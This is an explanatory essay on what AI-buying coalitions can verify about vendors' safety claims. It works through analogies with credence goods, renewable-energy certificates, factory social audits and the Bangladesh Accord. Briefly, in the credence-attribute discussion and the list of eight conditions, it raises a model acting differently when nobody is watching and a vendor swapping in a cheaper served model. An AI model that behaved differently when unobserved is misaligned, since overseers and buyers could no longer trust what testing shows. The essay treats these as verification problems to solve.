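# What AI buyers can verify: limits on the safety conditions a purchasing coalition can demand

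## Buyer conditions and the kinds of quality a buyer can check

A buyer coalition is a group of purchasers who agree to set the same conditions for their suppliers, which a vendor must meet to win or keep the coalition's business. Clothing brands set conditions for the factories that sew for them, and large companies set conditions on where their electricity comes from. Companies and public bodies could likewise set safety conditions for vendors of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them.

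The arrangement is appealing largely because it needs no new law. It still requires a way to find out whether a vendor has met the condition, and a consequence for the vendor if it has not.

Suppose fifty companies, among them a bank, a hospital group and a supermarket chain, draft a shared condition that says only "The vendor's AI must be safe." All fifty can sign it, and so can every vendor. Then a vendor releases a new model and somebody has to decide whether it complies. The bank is thinking of leaked account data, the hospital group of a wrong dose, and a third member of the model helping a stranger build a weapon. The vendor replies that it tested the model carefully and believes it to be safe. The coalition has no agreed result to check that reply against, no right to see the tests, and nobody whose ruling the vendor has promised to accept. The condition therefore gives its members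 no power beyond the one they already had, which was to stop buying.

### Search, experience and credence attributes

Safety is hard for buyers to verify partly because of the kind of quality it is. Economists classify a product's qualities by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson made the first such distinction in 1970, between search qualities, which a buyer can judge by inspection before purchase, and experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only afterwards. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* gives the style of a dress as an example of the first and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which remain expensive to judge even after purchase. For example, a car owner whose engine runs again after a repair still does not know whether it needed the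 new part.

One product usually has attributes of all three kinds. A shopper can read the price and weight of a can of tuna before buying it and learn its taste by eating it, but can't tell either way whether the fishing boat killed dolphins. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, list dolphin-friendly fishing among the typical credence attributes, along with organic farming and low-emission electricity.

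The qualities of an AI model divide in the same way. Before signing anything, a company can look up the price and check whether the vendor has published a safety policy. In the first weeks of use, it learns how well the model answers its customers. It can't learn from ordinary use how well the vendor guards the model against theft, or whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is watching. The word "safe" combines qualities of different kinds, so a coalition has to separate them before it can check any of them.

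Buyers can catch a false claim about a search attribute by inspecting the product. A seller who makes a false claim about an experience attribute loses the next sale, and a warranty can increase the loss. Neither check works for credence attributes. Auriol and Schilizzi (2003), in *Quality Signaling through Certification*, give the example of a shirt sewn by an adult, which buyers cannot tell from one sewn by a child, though many would pay extra for it. A manufacturer that pays for adult labour cannot recover the cost, because its rivals can make the same claim without paying for adult labour. Buyers expect this, so they ignore the claims and choose the cheapest shirt. In the paper's model, quality falls to the lowest level that producers can supply, and if that level is worthless, the market disappears.

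The manufacturers in this model care only about profit. An AI developer may have other reasons to spend money on safety that no customer can see, such as the law, the views of its staff or fear of an accident, but its customers give it no incentive to do so.

The usual remedy is a certificate, a third party's statement that a product, organisation or quantity meets a written standard. The buyer can read the label before paying, so a credence attribute becomes, in effect, a search attribute. Certification requires equipment and trained staff, and much of their cost stays the same however much the producer sells. Auriol and Schilizzi therefore conclude that an independent body does the job better than producers certifying themselves. A coalition has a similar advantage over a single buyer, because credence attributes are expensive but perhaps not impossible to judge, and fifty companies can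 share the cost of one inspection.

This works only where the certifier has something to inspect. Auriol and Schilizzi set aside the question of whether the certifier deserves belief, and their certifier can always discover the true quality. That is plausible for the shirt, since an inspector can visit the factory and see who is sewing. An inspector can check some AI attributes in a similar way, such as who has access to the servers that hold a model. Other attributes depend on how a model behaves, which an inspector can sample but cannot observe in every situation its users will create. A certificate for such an attribute certifies a measurable proxy for the quality buyers care about.

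### What keeps an expert seller honest

Credence goods raise a further problem when the seller also decides what the buyer needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out the standard model. A customer has a problem that is either minor or major, and knows the odds but not which it is. The seller diagnoses the problem correctly, recommends a treatment, provides one and bills the customer. The expensive treatment cures either problem, while the cheap one cures only the minor one. Afterwards the customer sees whether the problem is gone, but may see nothing else.

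This allows three kinds of cheating. The seller can do too little (undertreatment), do more than the problem requires (overtreatment), or do the cheap job and bill for the expensive one (overcharging). In three of the four combinations of what the customer needs and what the customer gets, the car runs and the customer is satisfied. The customer can detect only undertreatment, because it leaves the car broken.

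To see what stops the cheating, suppose a small repair costs a garage $100, a large one costs $300, and one car in four needs the large repair.

Suppose first that the customer can prove which repair the garage did, for instance because the mechanic left the old part in the trunk. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this verifiability. The garage can no longer bill for work it skipped, but it may still recommend whichever repair earns it more. Customers can see this incentive in the price list. At $150 for a small job and $450 for a large one, the garage makes $50 on the small job and $150 on the large one, so it has a reason to recommend the large one for every car. At $150 and $350, it makes $50 either way and has no reason to lie. In the model, garages end up posting prices with equal margins because customers trust those prices. This requires customers to know the garage's costs, which Dulleck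 and Kerschbamer admit is a very strong assumption.

Now suppose the customer cannot tell one repair from the other, but the law requires the garage to fix the problem (the liability assumption). Customers expect a bill for the large repair whichever repair is done, so only the higher price on the list matters to them. Garages settle on one flat price and do the cheapest repair that works. Competition pushes the flat price down to the average cost, which is $100 plus a quarter of the extra $200, or $150.

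With neither protection, the garage does the $100 repair on every car and bills for the $300 one. One customer in four pays for a car that still does not run. Customers expect this, and if a working car is not worth enough to them, they stay away.

The result also assumes that customers are alike and that a customer who has heard the diagnosis must go ahead with that seller. If both assumptions hold, together with either verifiability or liability, the market removes the fraud at no cost. AI purchasing fits some of these assumptions better than others.

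| Assumption | What it prevents | The position of an AI buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Charging for work not done | The buyer sees the model's answers but not the tests and safeguards behind them |
| Liability | Undertreatment | The buyer may notice everyday failures; rare ones may never show, or may harm outsiders |
| Customers are alike | Different treatment for different customers | A bank and a hospital need different protections, though a shared condition gives them one minimum |
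| Customers stay after the diagnosis | Paying several experts for the same diagnosis | Few outsiders have enough access to give a second opinion |

The liability row matters most. A car that needed a new engine but got an oil change won't start, so the owner knows the repair was inadequate. An AI model may work for years with weak safeguards before it has the kind of failure that strong ones were needed to prevent, if it ever does. The buyer therefore loses the one signal that cheated customers have in the economic model. Liability, which relies on that signal, mattered far more than verifiability when Dulleck and colleagues tested both in the laboratory.

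Like the mechanic, an AI vendor also makes the diagnosis. It tests its own model, decides how dangerous the model is and decides how much protection that danger calls for. Sheldon (2016), in *Certification Mechanisms for Credence Attributes of Foods*, complains that research on food labels has mostly skipped the diagnosis stage. A label can show that shoppers got the quality the producer claimed, but not whether they needed it. Sheldon cites critics who accuse the experts behind the 2015 US dietary guidelines of overlooking relevant evidence on saturated fat. A coalition that copies its conditions from vendors' policies accepts the vendors' judgment of the danger as well as their choice of protections.

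### Knowing something and proving it

A buyer who knows that something is wrong may still be unable to act on it. For example, the bank's engineers might notice the model giving worse answers and suspect that the vendor has switched to a cheaper version. Even if they are right, the vendor can deny it, and an arbitrator will want records that the vendor holds.

Contract theorists call a fact observable if the contracting parties can see it, and verifiable if they can establish it with evidence that an outside party, such as an arbitrator or a court, would accept. In *Incomplete Contracts and the Courts*, Engert describes the field's dominant assumption that the parties can see an important fact but a court cannot confirm it, and so cannot enforce a contract that depends on it. Critics dispute this assumption. For AI, it often overstates what the buyer can see, since the vendor may be the only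 party that knows the truth about a credence attribute.

*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) treats verifiability as a matter of cost. A fact is nonverifiable when proving it at trial costs more than the value the contract term adds by improving the parties' behaviour. Courts choose between the evidence that self-interested parties bring them, and do not investigate for themselves. If a contract calls for a ten-pound widget, each side brings its own weighing and the court decides which to believe. If it calls for a widget "of merchantable quality", the court must first decide what counts as evidence of quality, which could include weight among other things.

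"Must be safe" is a vague term, like "merchantable". Scott and Triantis defend vague terms such as "best efforts", which are common in commercial contracts. These terms cost little to draft, they let a court choose the right measure with hindsight, and the parties pay to litigate their meaning only if a dispute arises. This defence is weaker for AI safety. In many commercial disputes a court can use market prices or trade usage as a benchmark, but the coalition has no comparable benchmark for a safe model, and the vendor holds most of the evidence. Scott and Triantis also show that parties can allocate the burden of proof in the contract. This is a partial fix, because a vendor that has to prove compliance has a reason to disclose its evidence.

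Precise terms can also fail because nobody can list in advance everything that will matter. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant that signs a long contract with the coal mine next door. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many possible impurities, and ten years later the one that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. An AI condition that names the tests of 2026 will likewise become outdated as models change. Making the contract longer does not solve the problem either. Hart notes that American governments' contracts with private prisons cover food, hygiene, health care and recreation in detail but leave large gaps on guards' use of force and the quality of staff, so a contractor can meet every clause on meals while saving money on guards.

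### Five steps from wording to consequence

A condition has to pass five steps before it binds a vendor. Take a requirement that vendors report serious incidents within fifteen days.

1. *A defined test.* The contract must settle what counts as serious and when the fifteen days begin. Otherwise a vendor can call an incident minor, or start counting when its internal review ends.
2. *Access to evidence.* An incident that the vendor keeps quiet may leave no trace on the buyers' side. Somebody needs a right to see internal logs.
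3. *An independent judge.* A vendor's own declaration that it reported everything is an attestation, a formal statement that something is so. Third parties can also make attestations, and these deserve as much confidence as the evidence that the third party saw.
4. *A result that reaches buyers.* If the judge finds a late report and a confidentiality agreement keeps the finding inside the vendor, all fifty companies renew their contracts in ignorance.
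5. *A consequence for failure.* The finding has to cost the vendor something, such as a refund or the loss of the contract.

A condition that fails at any step may still produce a lot of paperwork. Paper compliance means meeting a condition by producing documents, whether or not the practice they describe exists. It is most likely when the test requires a document and nobody has the right to check it against the actual practice.

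### Eight candidate conditions

The fifty companies could replace their one-line draft with any of eight more specific conditions. All eight concern AI models, which are programs whose behaviour comes mainly from training on large amounts of data rather than from handwritten rules.

1. *Publish a safety framework and keep to it.* A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. Anyone can check that the document exists. Keeping to it is a credence attribute.
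2. *Hold a management-system certificate.* An outside body confirms that the organisation has procedures for managing a subject and follows them. ISO 9000 is the familiar example for product quality and ISO 14000 for the environment. The certificate covers the organisation and does not grade any particular model.
3. *Protect model weights to a named standard.* Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. A thief who copies them can run the model without the vendor's safeguards.
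4. *Report serious incidents by a deadline.* An incident is an event in which an AI system, or a failure to secure one, causes harm or comes close to it.
5. *Serve the model that testers examined, and give notice of changes.* To serve a model is to run it on computers that the vendor controls and send the answers to customers. Those customers hold no copy and cannot see directly which version produced an answer.
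6. *Admit an independent auditor.* An audit is an independent examination of a vendor's claims and practices that draws on evidence not open to the public. Its assurance level is the confidence it supports, given the access and methods the auditor used.
7. *Keep catastrophic risk below a stated level.* Catastrophic risk is the probability that an AI system contributes to harm on a very large scale. Some developers publish risk reports, written arguments with evidence about how much severe risk their models pose.
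8. *Supply an aligned model.* Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is observing it. Until somebody attaches a test to the word "aligned", this condition is close to the fifty companies' first draft.

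## How renewable electricity purchases are counted, and what the count leaves out

Low-emission electricity is a credence attribute that companies have learned to certify on a large scale. A factory can't tell whether its power comes from wind or coal, because its machines run equally well on both and all the generators on a grid feed the same wires. Braslawsky, Jones and Sotos (2016), in *Making credible renewable electricity usage claims*, explain that a company on a shared grid can therefore claim to use renewable power only through contracts and certificates that meet set criteria.

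The three wrote as advisers to RE100, a group of large companies that have each set a public target year for using only renewable electricity. CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data from companies, manages the members' annual progress reporting. Unlike the conditions the fifty companies want to draft, RE100's technical criteria bind the buyers. A wind farm's operator makes no commitment to RE100 and only has to supply certificates that members can count.

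### One megawatt-hour from meter to claim

Suppose a Danish wind farm sends one megawatt-hour (MWh) into the grid, about as much as a European household uses in three or four months. A meter at the connection point records it, and the grid operator or another approved body reports the reading, so a buyer doesn't have to trust the wind farm's owner. The wind farm's earnings from electricity also depend on this reading, so whoever pays for the electricity has a reason to object to an inflated figure.

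An official body then uses the reading to issue a guarantee of origin, the European form of renewable energy certificate. This electronic record has a unique number and lists the plant's location and type, when it began operating and when it generated the power. EU law allows only one guarantee per megawatt-hour, so the wind farm cannot sell the same output twice.

The wind farm holds the guarantee in a registry account and can sell it separately from the electricity. If a Dutch supplier buys it, the guarantee moves from the seller's account in the Danish registry to the supplier's account in the Dutch one. The Association of Issuing Bodies (AIB) runs the hub that connects the national registries. The guarantee is only ever in one account, so two companies cannot own it at once.

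To use the guarantee, the supplier cancels it on behalf of a customer, after which nobody can resell it. North American registries call this retirement. The customer can then report one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, and an auditor can compare the claim with the cancellation record and the customer's electricity bills.

Other companies can still count the same wind power by accident after a buyer cancels its certificates. Suppose a grid carries 1,000 MWh, of which 300 come from wind and 700 from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. One company cancels certificates for all the wind power and reports zero emissions. If everyone else applies the grid average of 0.28 tonnes per MWh to the remaining 700 MWh, they report 196 tonnes, although the gas plants emitted 280. The other 84 tonnes go unreported because the grid average also includes the wind power that the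 company has already claimed.

The remedy is the residual mix, the emission rate of the electricity that nobody has claimed. In this example it is 0.4 tonnes per MWh, and using it brings the total back to 280. This protection is incomplete because the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, whose rules thousands of companies use to count their emissions, still allows use of the grid average. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes a proposal to remove that option.

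RE100 adds rules about which certificates its members may count. In 2022 it tightened its definition of the European market so that, as TaiyangNews reported, a country must belong to the AIB and have a grid connection to another qualifying country. This excludes Iceland, whose grid isn't connected to any other country's. RE100 also adopted a fifteen-year limit on the age of the plants that members buy from, with some exemptions. It later decided to exclude renewable power from plants that burn coal alongside a renewable fuel. An auditor can check location, age and fuel against records about the plant.

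The scheme can be checked because it counts a physical unit. A megawatt-hour is the same in Denmark as in Spain, and nobody has to judge its quality. Someone other than the seller reports the meter reading, and the serial number shows whether a certificate has already been used. Two auditors with the same records will compute the same total. Few of the eight AI conditions have comparable safeguards. For example, incidents can be counted, but those counts come from the vendor.

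### The same certificates with different effects

Suppose a company uses 100,000 MWh of electricity in a year and cancels 100,000 certificates. On a grid with a residual mix of 0.4 tonnes per MWh, its reported emissions from electricity fall from 40,000 tonnes to zero. Registry records can confirm that the company bought and cancelled the certificates, but the carbon dioxide avoided by the purchase depends on how much electricity the plants that issued them would have generated without it.

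The table works this out for four sources of certificates, assuming that gas plants emit 0.4 tonnes per MWh and coal plants 0.9.

| Source of the certificates | What would have happened without the purchase | Emissions avoided in the year |
|---|---|---|
| A hydroelectric dam from 1975 | The dam generates just as much | None |
| A new wind farm that replaces gas power | A one-in-four chance that nobody builds it | 10,000 tonnes on average |
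| A new wind farm that replaces gas power | Nobody builds it | 40,000 tonnes |
| A new wind farm that replaces coal power | Nobody builds it | 90,000 tonnes |

The company's report looks the same in all four cases, so it doesn't show whether the purchase caused something that would not have happened otherwise. Economists and carbon accountants call this additionality. If the certificates sold for one euro each, the dam's owner would earn €100,000, but the same water would flow through the turbines without the sale.

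RE100's age limit is a proxy for additionality. It excludes the dam and steers members' money towards newer plants. But a ten-year-old wind farm has no fuel to buy, so it will run whenever the wind blows, whether or not anyone wants its certificates. A long contract signed before construction is better evidence, particularly if a bank refused to lend without it. Even then, another customer might have signed a month later, or the new wind farm might have taken a grid connection that a rival project would have used. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the company hadn't bought the electricity. A coalition that pays for AI safeguards would have the same trouble counting the accidents those safeguards prevented.

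### What certificates did to reported emissions

*Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Bjørn et al., 2022) estimates how much certificates inflate companies' reported emissions cuts. It covers 115 companies whose climate targets were approved by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks corporate targets against the goals of the Paris Agreement. Between 2015 and 2019, these companies reported a combined 31% cut in emissions from purchased energy. About two-thirds of that cut came from certificates that were unlikely to have reduced emissions. Without them, the reduction was closer to 10%, according to Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops*. A cut of that size would barely fit a path to keeping warming well below 2°C. Bjørn and colleagues calculated that if the pattern continued, 42% of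 the cuts the companies had pledged in emissions from purchased energy would not happen.

The study did not observe what would have happened without the certificates either. It relied on earlier research that found buying certificates had little effect on whether new plants were built, and it removed the reductions that companies had claimed through them. If some of the certificates helped finance a new plant, the true reduction is between 10% and 31%. The finding that most of the reported progress depended on certificates is firmer, because it comes from the companies' own disclosures.

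In a statement on the certificates quoted in Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits*, the SBTi acknowledged growing concern about "low-impact instruments" that lower reported emissions without real-world change. It said the problem went beyond the SBTi and the best solution was to revise the accounting rules.

Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025), in *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, later tested how stricter rules would change the reported emissions of 206 companies. The three restrictions they tested concerned how near the plant was, how old it was, and whether the company had a power purchase agreement, a contract to buy a plant's output directly. Up to half of the companies would fall behind on their targets, while a small group that had already switched to certificates meeting the new rules would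 look better. An auditor can check all three restrictions, but a purchase could satisfy any of them without causing anyone to build a plant.

### The dispute over hourly matching

The GHG Protocol is revising its rules for scope 2 emissions, which come from the electricity, steam, heat and cooling that a company buys. Its 2015 guidance requires companies with certificates or similar contracts to report two figures. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid, and the market-based figure reflects what the company chose to buy. For the market-based figure, companies can match certificates to their electricity use over a whole year.

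Annual matching lets a company count surplus solar power from the day against electricity it uses at night. Suppose the company with 100,000 certificates runs a data centre that draws the same power day and night, and all its certificates come from solar farms. Its annual score is 100%. If it had to match each hour separately, its score could not exceed about 50%, because about half of its electricity use falls in hours of darkness.

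The proposed revision would require large organisations to match their purchases to their electricity use by the hour and to buy from plants that could plausibly deliver power to where they use it. Smaller organisations could keep matching by the year. The working group of about 45 experts that drafted the revision was divided over the hourly requirement. According to the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Limitations of Hourly Matching Claims Webinar* (2025), a presentation critical of the requirement, 46% of the group fully supported it in June 2025 and more than a third voted against it.

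The hourly rule did worse in the public consultation, which closed in January 2026. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports 909 ratings of the rule, with 22% supportive and 70% expressing low or no support. These figures depend heavily on who replied. Companies, which would bear the cost, supplied almost half of the ratings, and only 12% of them were in favour. Among the 21 data and software providers, some of which could sell compliance tools, 81% were in favour. Non-profits and academics split almost evenly.

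Nearly all supporters of hourly rules gave "solar at night" as a reason, and most also argued that the rules would reward storage and other sources that can supply power when wind and sun cannot. Riepin and Brown (2024), in *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts ...*, simulated buyers who cover every hour of their use with carbon-free power, and found that this hourly matching contributed significantly to lower emissions across the whole electricity system, even as grids became cleaner.

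The most common objection, shared by 87% of opponents, was that an hourly requirement would drive companies out of a voluntary market. Almost as many cited the burden of data and audits. Many utilities do not supply hourly readings, and many registries cannot yet issue hourly certificates, especially in parts of Africa and Asia. Companies can easily leave the voluntary market because nobody requires them to buy clean power. A rule that makes each claim more accurate could therefore reduce the total amount of clean power companies buy.

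Other opponents dispute what the market-based figure is for. The American Council on Renewable Energy (ACORE, 2026) argues that buying clean electricity and using it are separate activities, and that this figure should record the buying. On that view, using solar certificates to cover a night shift is not misleading, because the company did buy the solar power. The argument is consistent, but it means the figure can't support the claim that a company uses renewable electricity, which is what most people understand when a company says it "runs on" renewable energy.

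Hourly matching would also leave additionality unresolved. The dam from 1975 can generate at three in the morning, so its certificate would match the data centre's use at that hour. Some critics of the proposal complained that it lacked a third requirement, that the power come from new projects. Riepin and Brown's result concerns buyers whose demand leads to investment, and buying the output of existing dams may not lead to any.

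In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board considered a compromise between the two camps. The minutes of the meeting, GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), record a straw poll in which a supermajority backed developing two market-based figures, each supporting different claims. One would follow the stricter approach, with requirements on time, place and new capacity. The other would keep annual matching and broad geographic boundaries so that more companies take part. The board has not yet decided whether companies must report both. The Protocol and the International Organization for Standardization plan a joint consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and a final standard in the fourth quarter of 2028.

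Some buyers and standard-setters are moving toward hourly matching sooner. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google tracks its clean energy with hourly certificates. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that the SBTi has made hourly matching optional for now. But *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that the SBTi's new rules will make major energy users disclose how closely their clean electricity matches their hourly use.

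For companies that do not want to wait, GHG Protocol (2026) recommends reporting physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of climate actions separately, without subtracting one from another. An auditor can recompute the market-based figure from meter readings and registry records. Estimating the effect of a purchase requires a model of which plants would have opened, and which would have burned fuel, if the company had bought nothing. Buyers can examine the model's assumptions but cannot check its estimate against a meter reading.

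## What factory audits find and what they miss

Large buyers send people to inspect how factories treat their workers, because no meter can record it. These inspections, called social audits, compare working conditions with a code of conduct, the list of labour standards that a buyer makes its suppliers accept. Thousands of multinational companies use social audits, including every American company in the Fortune 500, according to *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016).

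### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a retailer wants to check a shirt factory with 800 workers. The retailer's code limits work to 60 hours a week, bans child labour, and requires safe exits and the legal minimum wage. The retailer hires an auditing firm, which turns each rule into yes-or-no questions. The large auditing firm that gave Short and colleagues its records used 28 questions for health and safety alone, on topics such as blocked exits, first-aid supplies and toilets.

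A factory gets several weeks' notice of an audit unless it is unannounced. The auditors walk through the building, read the timecards, payroll and age documents, and interview some of the workers. Their report lists the violations, and the factory agrees to a corrective action plan stating what it will fix and by when. A re-audit usually covers only the areas where the first team found problems.

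Suppose that people at this factory really work 72 hours a week. A clerk can prepare a second set of timecards showing 58 hours, and a payroll to match. Auditors can compare the timecards with the payroll, but the same clerk wrote both. Auditing firms train their staff to spot manipulated payrolls, and a good auditor may notice that the factory shipped more shirts than 58-hour weeks could produce.

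The interviews would expose the false timecards if workers told the truth. But a supervisor can coach them beforehand, and anyone who answers honestly may lose their job or lose the factory its order. Some workers also have their own reasons to lie. The Institute of Development Studies' *Report on the ETI Impact Assessment 2006* (2006) found that migrant workers without children tended to want as many hours as possible, and that some workers complained when shorter hours cut their pay.

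The factory can also send part of the order to another workshop or to people who sew at home. If it tells nobody, the auditors inspect only the factory and miss the violations at the other sites. The Institute's researchers wanted to interview homeworkers but could not get their contact details from the suppliers.

It is hard to know how often these methods succeed, because a successful deception produces an ordinary clean report. Buyers have suspected a problem since at least November 2006, when Tesco, Marks and Spencer and other British retailers met to discuss what the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Getting smarter at auditing* calls a "growing crisis" in ethical trade auditing.

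### Fire doors and the freedom to organise

Some parts of a code of conduct are hard to check even in a factory that hides nothing. An inspector can test a fire door, look at the wiring and compare the wage on a payslip with the legal minimum. But a tour of the building won't show whether workers could start a union without losing their jobs, or how a supervisor speaks to the women on the sewing line when there are no visitors. These conditions depend on relationships and on what people expect to happen if they complain.

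Labour researchers use the term "outcome standards" for results such as safe wiring and legal wages. Process rights, such as the right to join a union and bargain collectively, let workers press for better conditions themselves.

The Institute's study shows how differently codes affect the two. The Ethical Trading Initiative (ETI), an alliance of companies, trade unions and charities with a common labour code, commissioned it to find out whether the code helped workers. The researchers studied 25 farms, packhouses and factories in India, Vietnam, South Africa, Costa Rica and the UK. They asked managers and workers what had changed since the code was introduced, and why.

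| Change that codes helped to bring about | Sites, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Better health and safety | 20 |
| Shorter working hours | 16 |
| At least the minimum wage for some workers who had not been getting it | 9 |
| Less discrimination | 5 |
| Some contribution to freedom of association | 5 |
| More union members, or a new collective agreement | 0 |

*The ETI code of labour practice* (Barrientos and Smith, 2006) also reports that permanent workers gained most, while migrant and contract workers saw little change. The sample was small, and laws and other pressures contributed to some of the improvements. Several suppliers declined to take part, so the sites probably had better practices than average, which makes the zero in the last row more telling.

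The study also shows how a factory can satisfy an auditor on process rights without granting them. All six Indian sites had a workers' committee, four of them because of codes. An auditor can easily confirm that a committee exists, but none of the sites had a union. In Costa Rica, almost all workers said the company now told them they were free to join a union, yet some still thought they could be sacked for it. According to evidence in the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on International Development Written Evidence*, auditors commonly pass Chinese workplaces on freedom of association, even though China forbids free trade unions to organise.

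Short and colleagues left union rights out of their count of violations because auditors apply those rules only to certain factories or interpret them differently from country to country.

Codes can sometimes change relationships. On the Costa Rican banana farms, managers and workers both reported that supervisors treated people much better. But the ETI member company owned those farms, so it had more influence over the supervisors than a buyer has over a supplier's staff.

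### A certified factory in Karachi

Auditors can get even fire exits wrong, though these are among the easiest things in a code to inspect. On 20 August 2012, the Italian company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012) records that the factory burned three weeks later, on 11 September. More than 250 workers died. A news report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* describes barred windows and only one open exit, which were dangerous however the fire started.

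Social Accountability International wrote the standard behind the certificate, and a related body accredited the companies that certify factories against that standard. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* points out that neither inspects factories. RINA issued the certificate, but a subcontractor did the audit. Social Accountability International, whose reputation gave the certificate its value, was therefore three steps away from the factory.

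Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. Advance notice makes this possible, but it is less likely to explain the barred windows, which the auditors either did not see or did not treat as a reason to refuse the certificate.

After the Karachi factory fire, labour groups had to ask for information about the factory, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Factory certification body fails to assist victims of Karachi factory fire*. A buyer had the certificate but not the evidence behind it. *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reported that the owners' lawyer cited the certificate as proof that they ran a model business. Buyers can also use certificates to deflect blame.

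In 2018, survivors and labour groups filed a complaint against RINA under the OECD's procedure for multinational companies, with little consequence for RINA. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* says that months of mediation produced an agreement to pay the families and improve RINA's audits, but RINA refused to sign it.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013, seven months after the Karachi fire, the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. Global clothing brands and trade unions responded with the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh.

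The Accord employed its own engineers, so factories no longer chose their inspectors. It published inspection reports and repair plans for each factory by name. Brands had to pay prices that allowed for safe workplaces and stop buying from any factory that refused to operate safely. The Accord's witness signatories stressed these terms in a statement carried by Textile Focus. Unions could take a brand that broke its commitments to binding arbitration. The inspections covered fire, electrical and structural hazards, and later boilers, all of which an engineer can examine.

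By November 2017, about 95% of the factories in the Bangladesh Accord had removed lockable gates, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*. The programme now operates as the Bangladesh Safety Agreement. On 30 September 2026, the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* page listed 248 brands and 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers. Engineers had recorded 297,126 hazards in 76,804 inspections, and the average factory had completed 81% of its repairs. Buyers can also look up individual factories, including one with 1,250 workers that had completed 55% of its repairs and was behind schedule.

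The RMG Sustainability Council's *RSC BSA Progress Rate Report* (2026) separates repairs that engineers have verified from those that factories have only reported. Engineers had verified repairs to 81% of the 156,325 hazards at the factories covered in June 2026. A scheme that accepted factories' reports without checking them would publish a figure of 88%, which includes reported repairs that nobody had yet checked.

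Deaths are a better measure of success than repairs, but they are harder to interpret because one building collapse could change the count completely. The Centre for Policy Dialogue's *Emerging Concerns of Occupational Safety and Health of the RMG Industry* (2023) reports 15 deaths from workplace accidents in the Bangladeshi garment industry in 2017, two in 2019, one in 2020 and 13 in 2021. These numbers are tiny compared with the death toll at Rana Plaza.

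Critics have several complaints about the programme as run by the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), which took over the inspections in June 2020. The RSC's *Monthly Report November 2025* (2026) describes it as a joint initiative of the Bangladeshi industry, global brands and unions, so factory owners now have a say in the body that inspects them. The Daily Star reported that the RSC cannot legally force brands to leave a factory that makes no progress, a power that belongs to the separate agreement between brands and unions. The Centre for Policy Dialogue objects that civil society groups have too small a role in overseeing the inspectors.

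Repairs have also been slow. More than a decade after Rana Plaza, The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy* reported that only 665 of 1,800 factories had fixed every hazard from their first inspections, and attributed the delay partly to staff shortages. The programme covers only factories that its member brands list. The International Accord's *Condolences for the Mirpur Factory Fire Victims* (2025) reported that a fire in the Mirpur area of Dhaka in October 2025 killed at least 16 people at premises that, to the Accord's knowledge, no member had listed.

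The model has since spread to Pakistan, where the Ali Enterprises factory burned. In February 2026 the International Accord announced that the parties to the Pakistan accord had agreed to renew it.

### A randomised trial of auditors' incentives

The Accord changed the inspectors, the publicity, the money and the law at once, so its record cannot show how much the inspectors' independence mattered. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested auditors' incentives more directly in a trial they ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

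Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who was supposed to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. Auditors needed a new licence every two years, could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for filing false reports. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly at a textile plant, the most common kind. At that price, some auditors probably skipped some of the readings.

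The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
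4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so that the researchers could compare the auditors' reports there with independent readings.

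Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, and placed 73% of them just below it, but the engineers found 59% of plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. Under the new system that share fell by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty.

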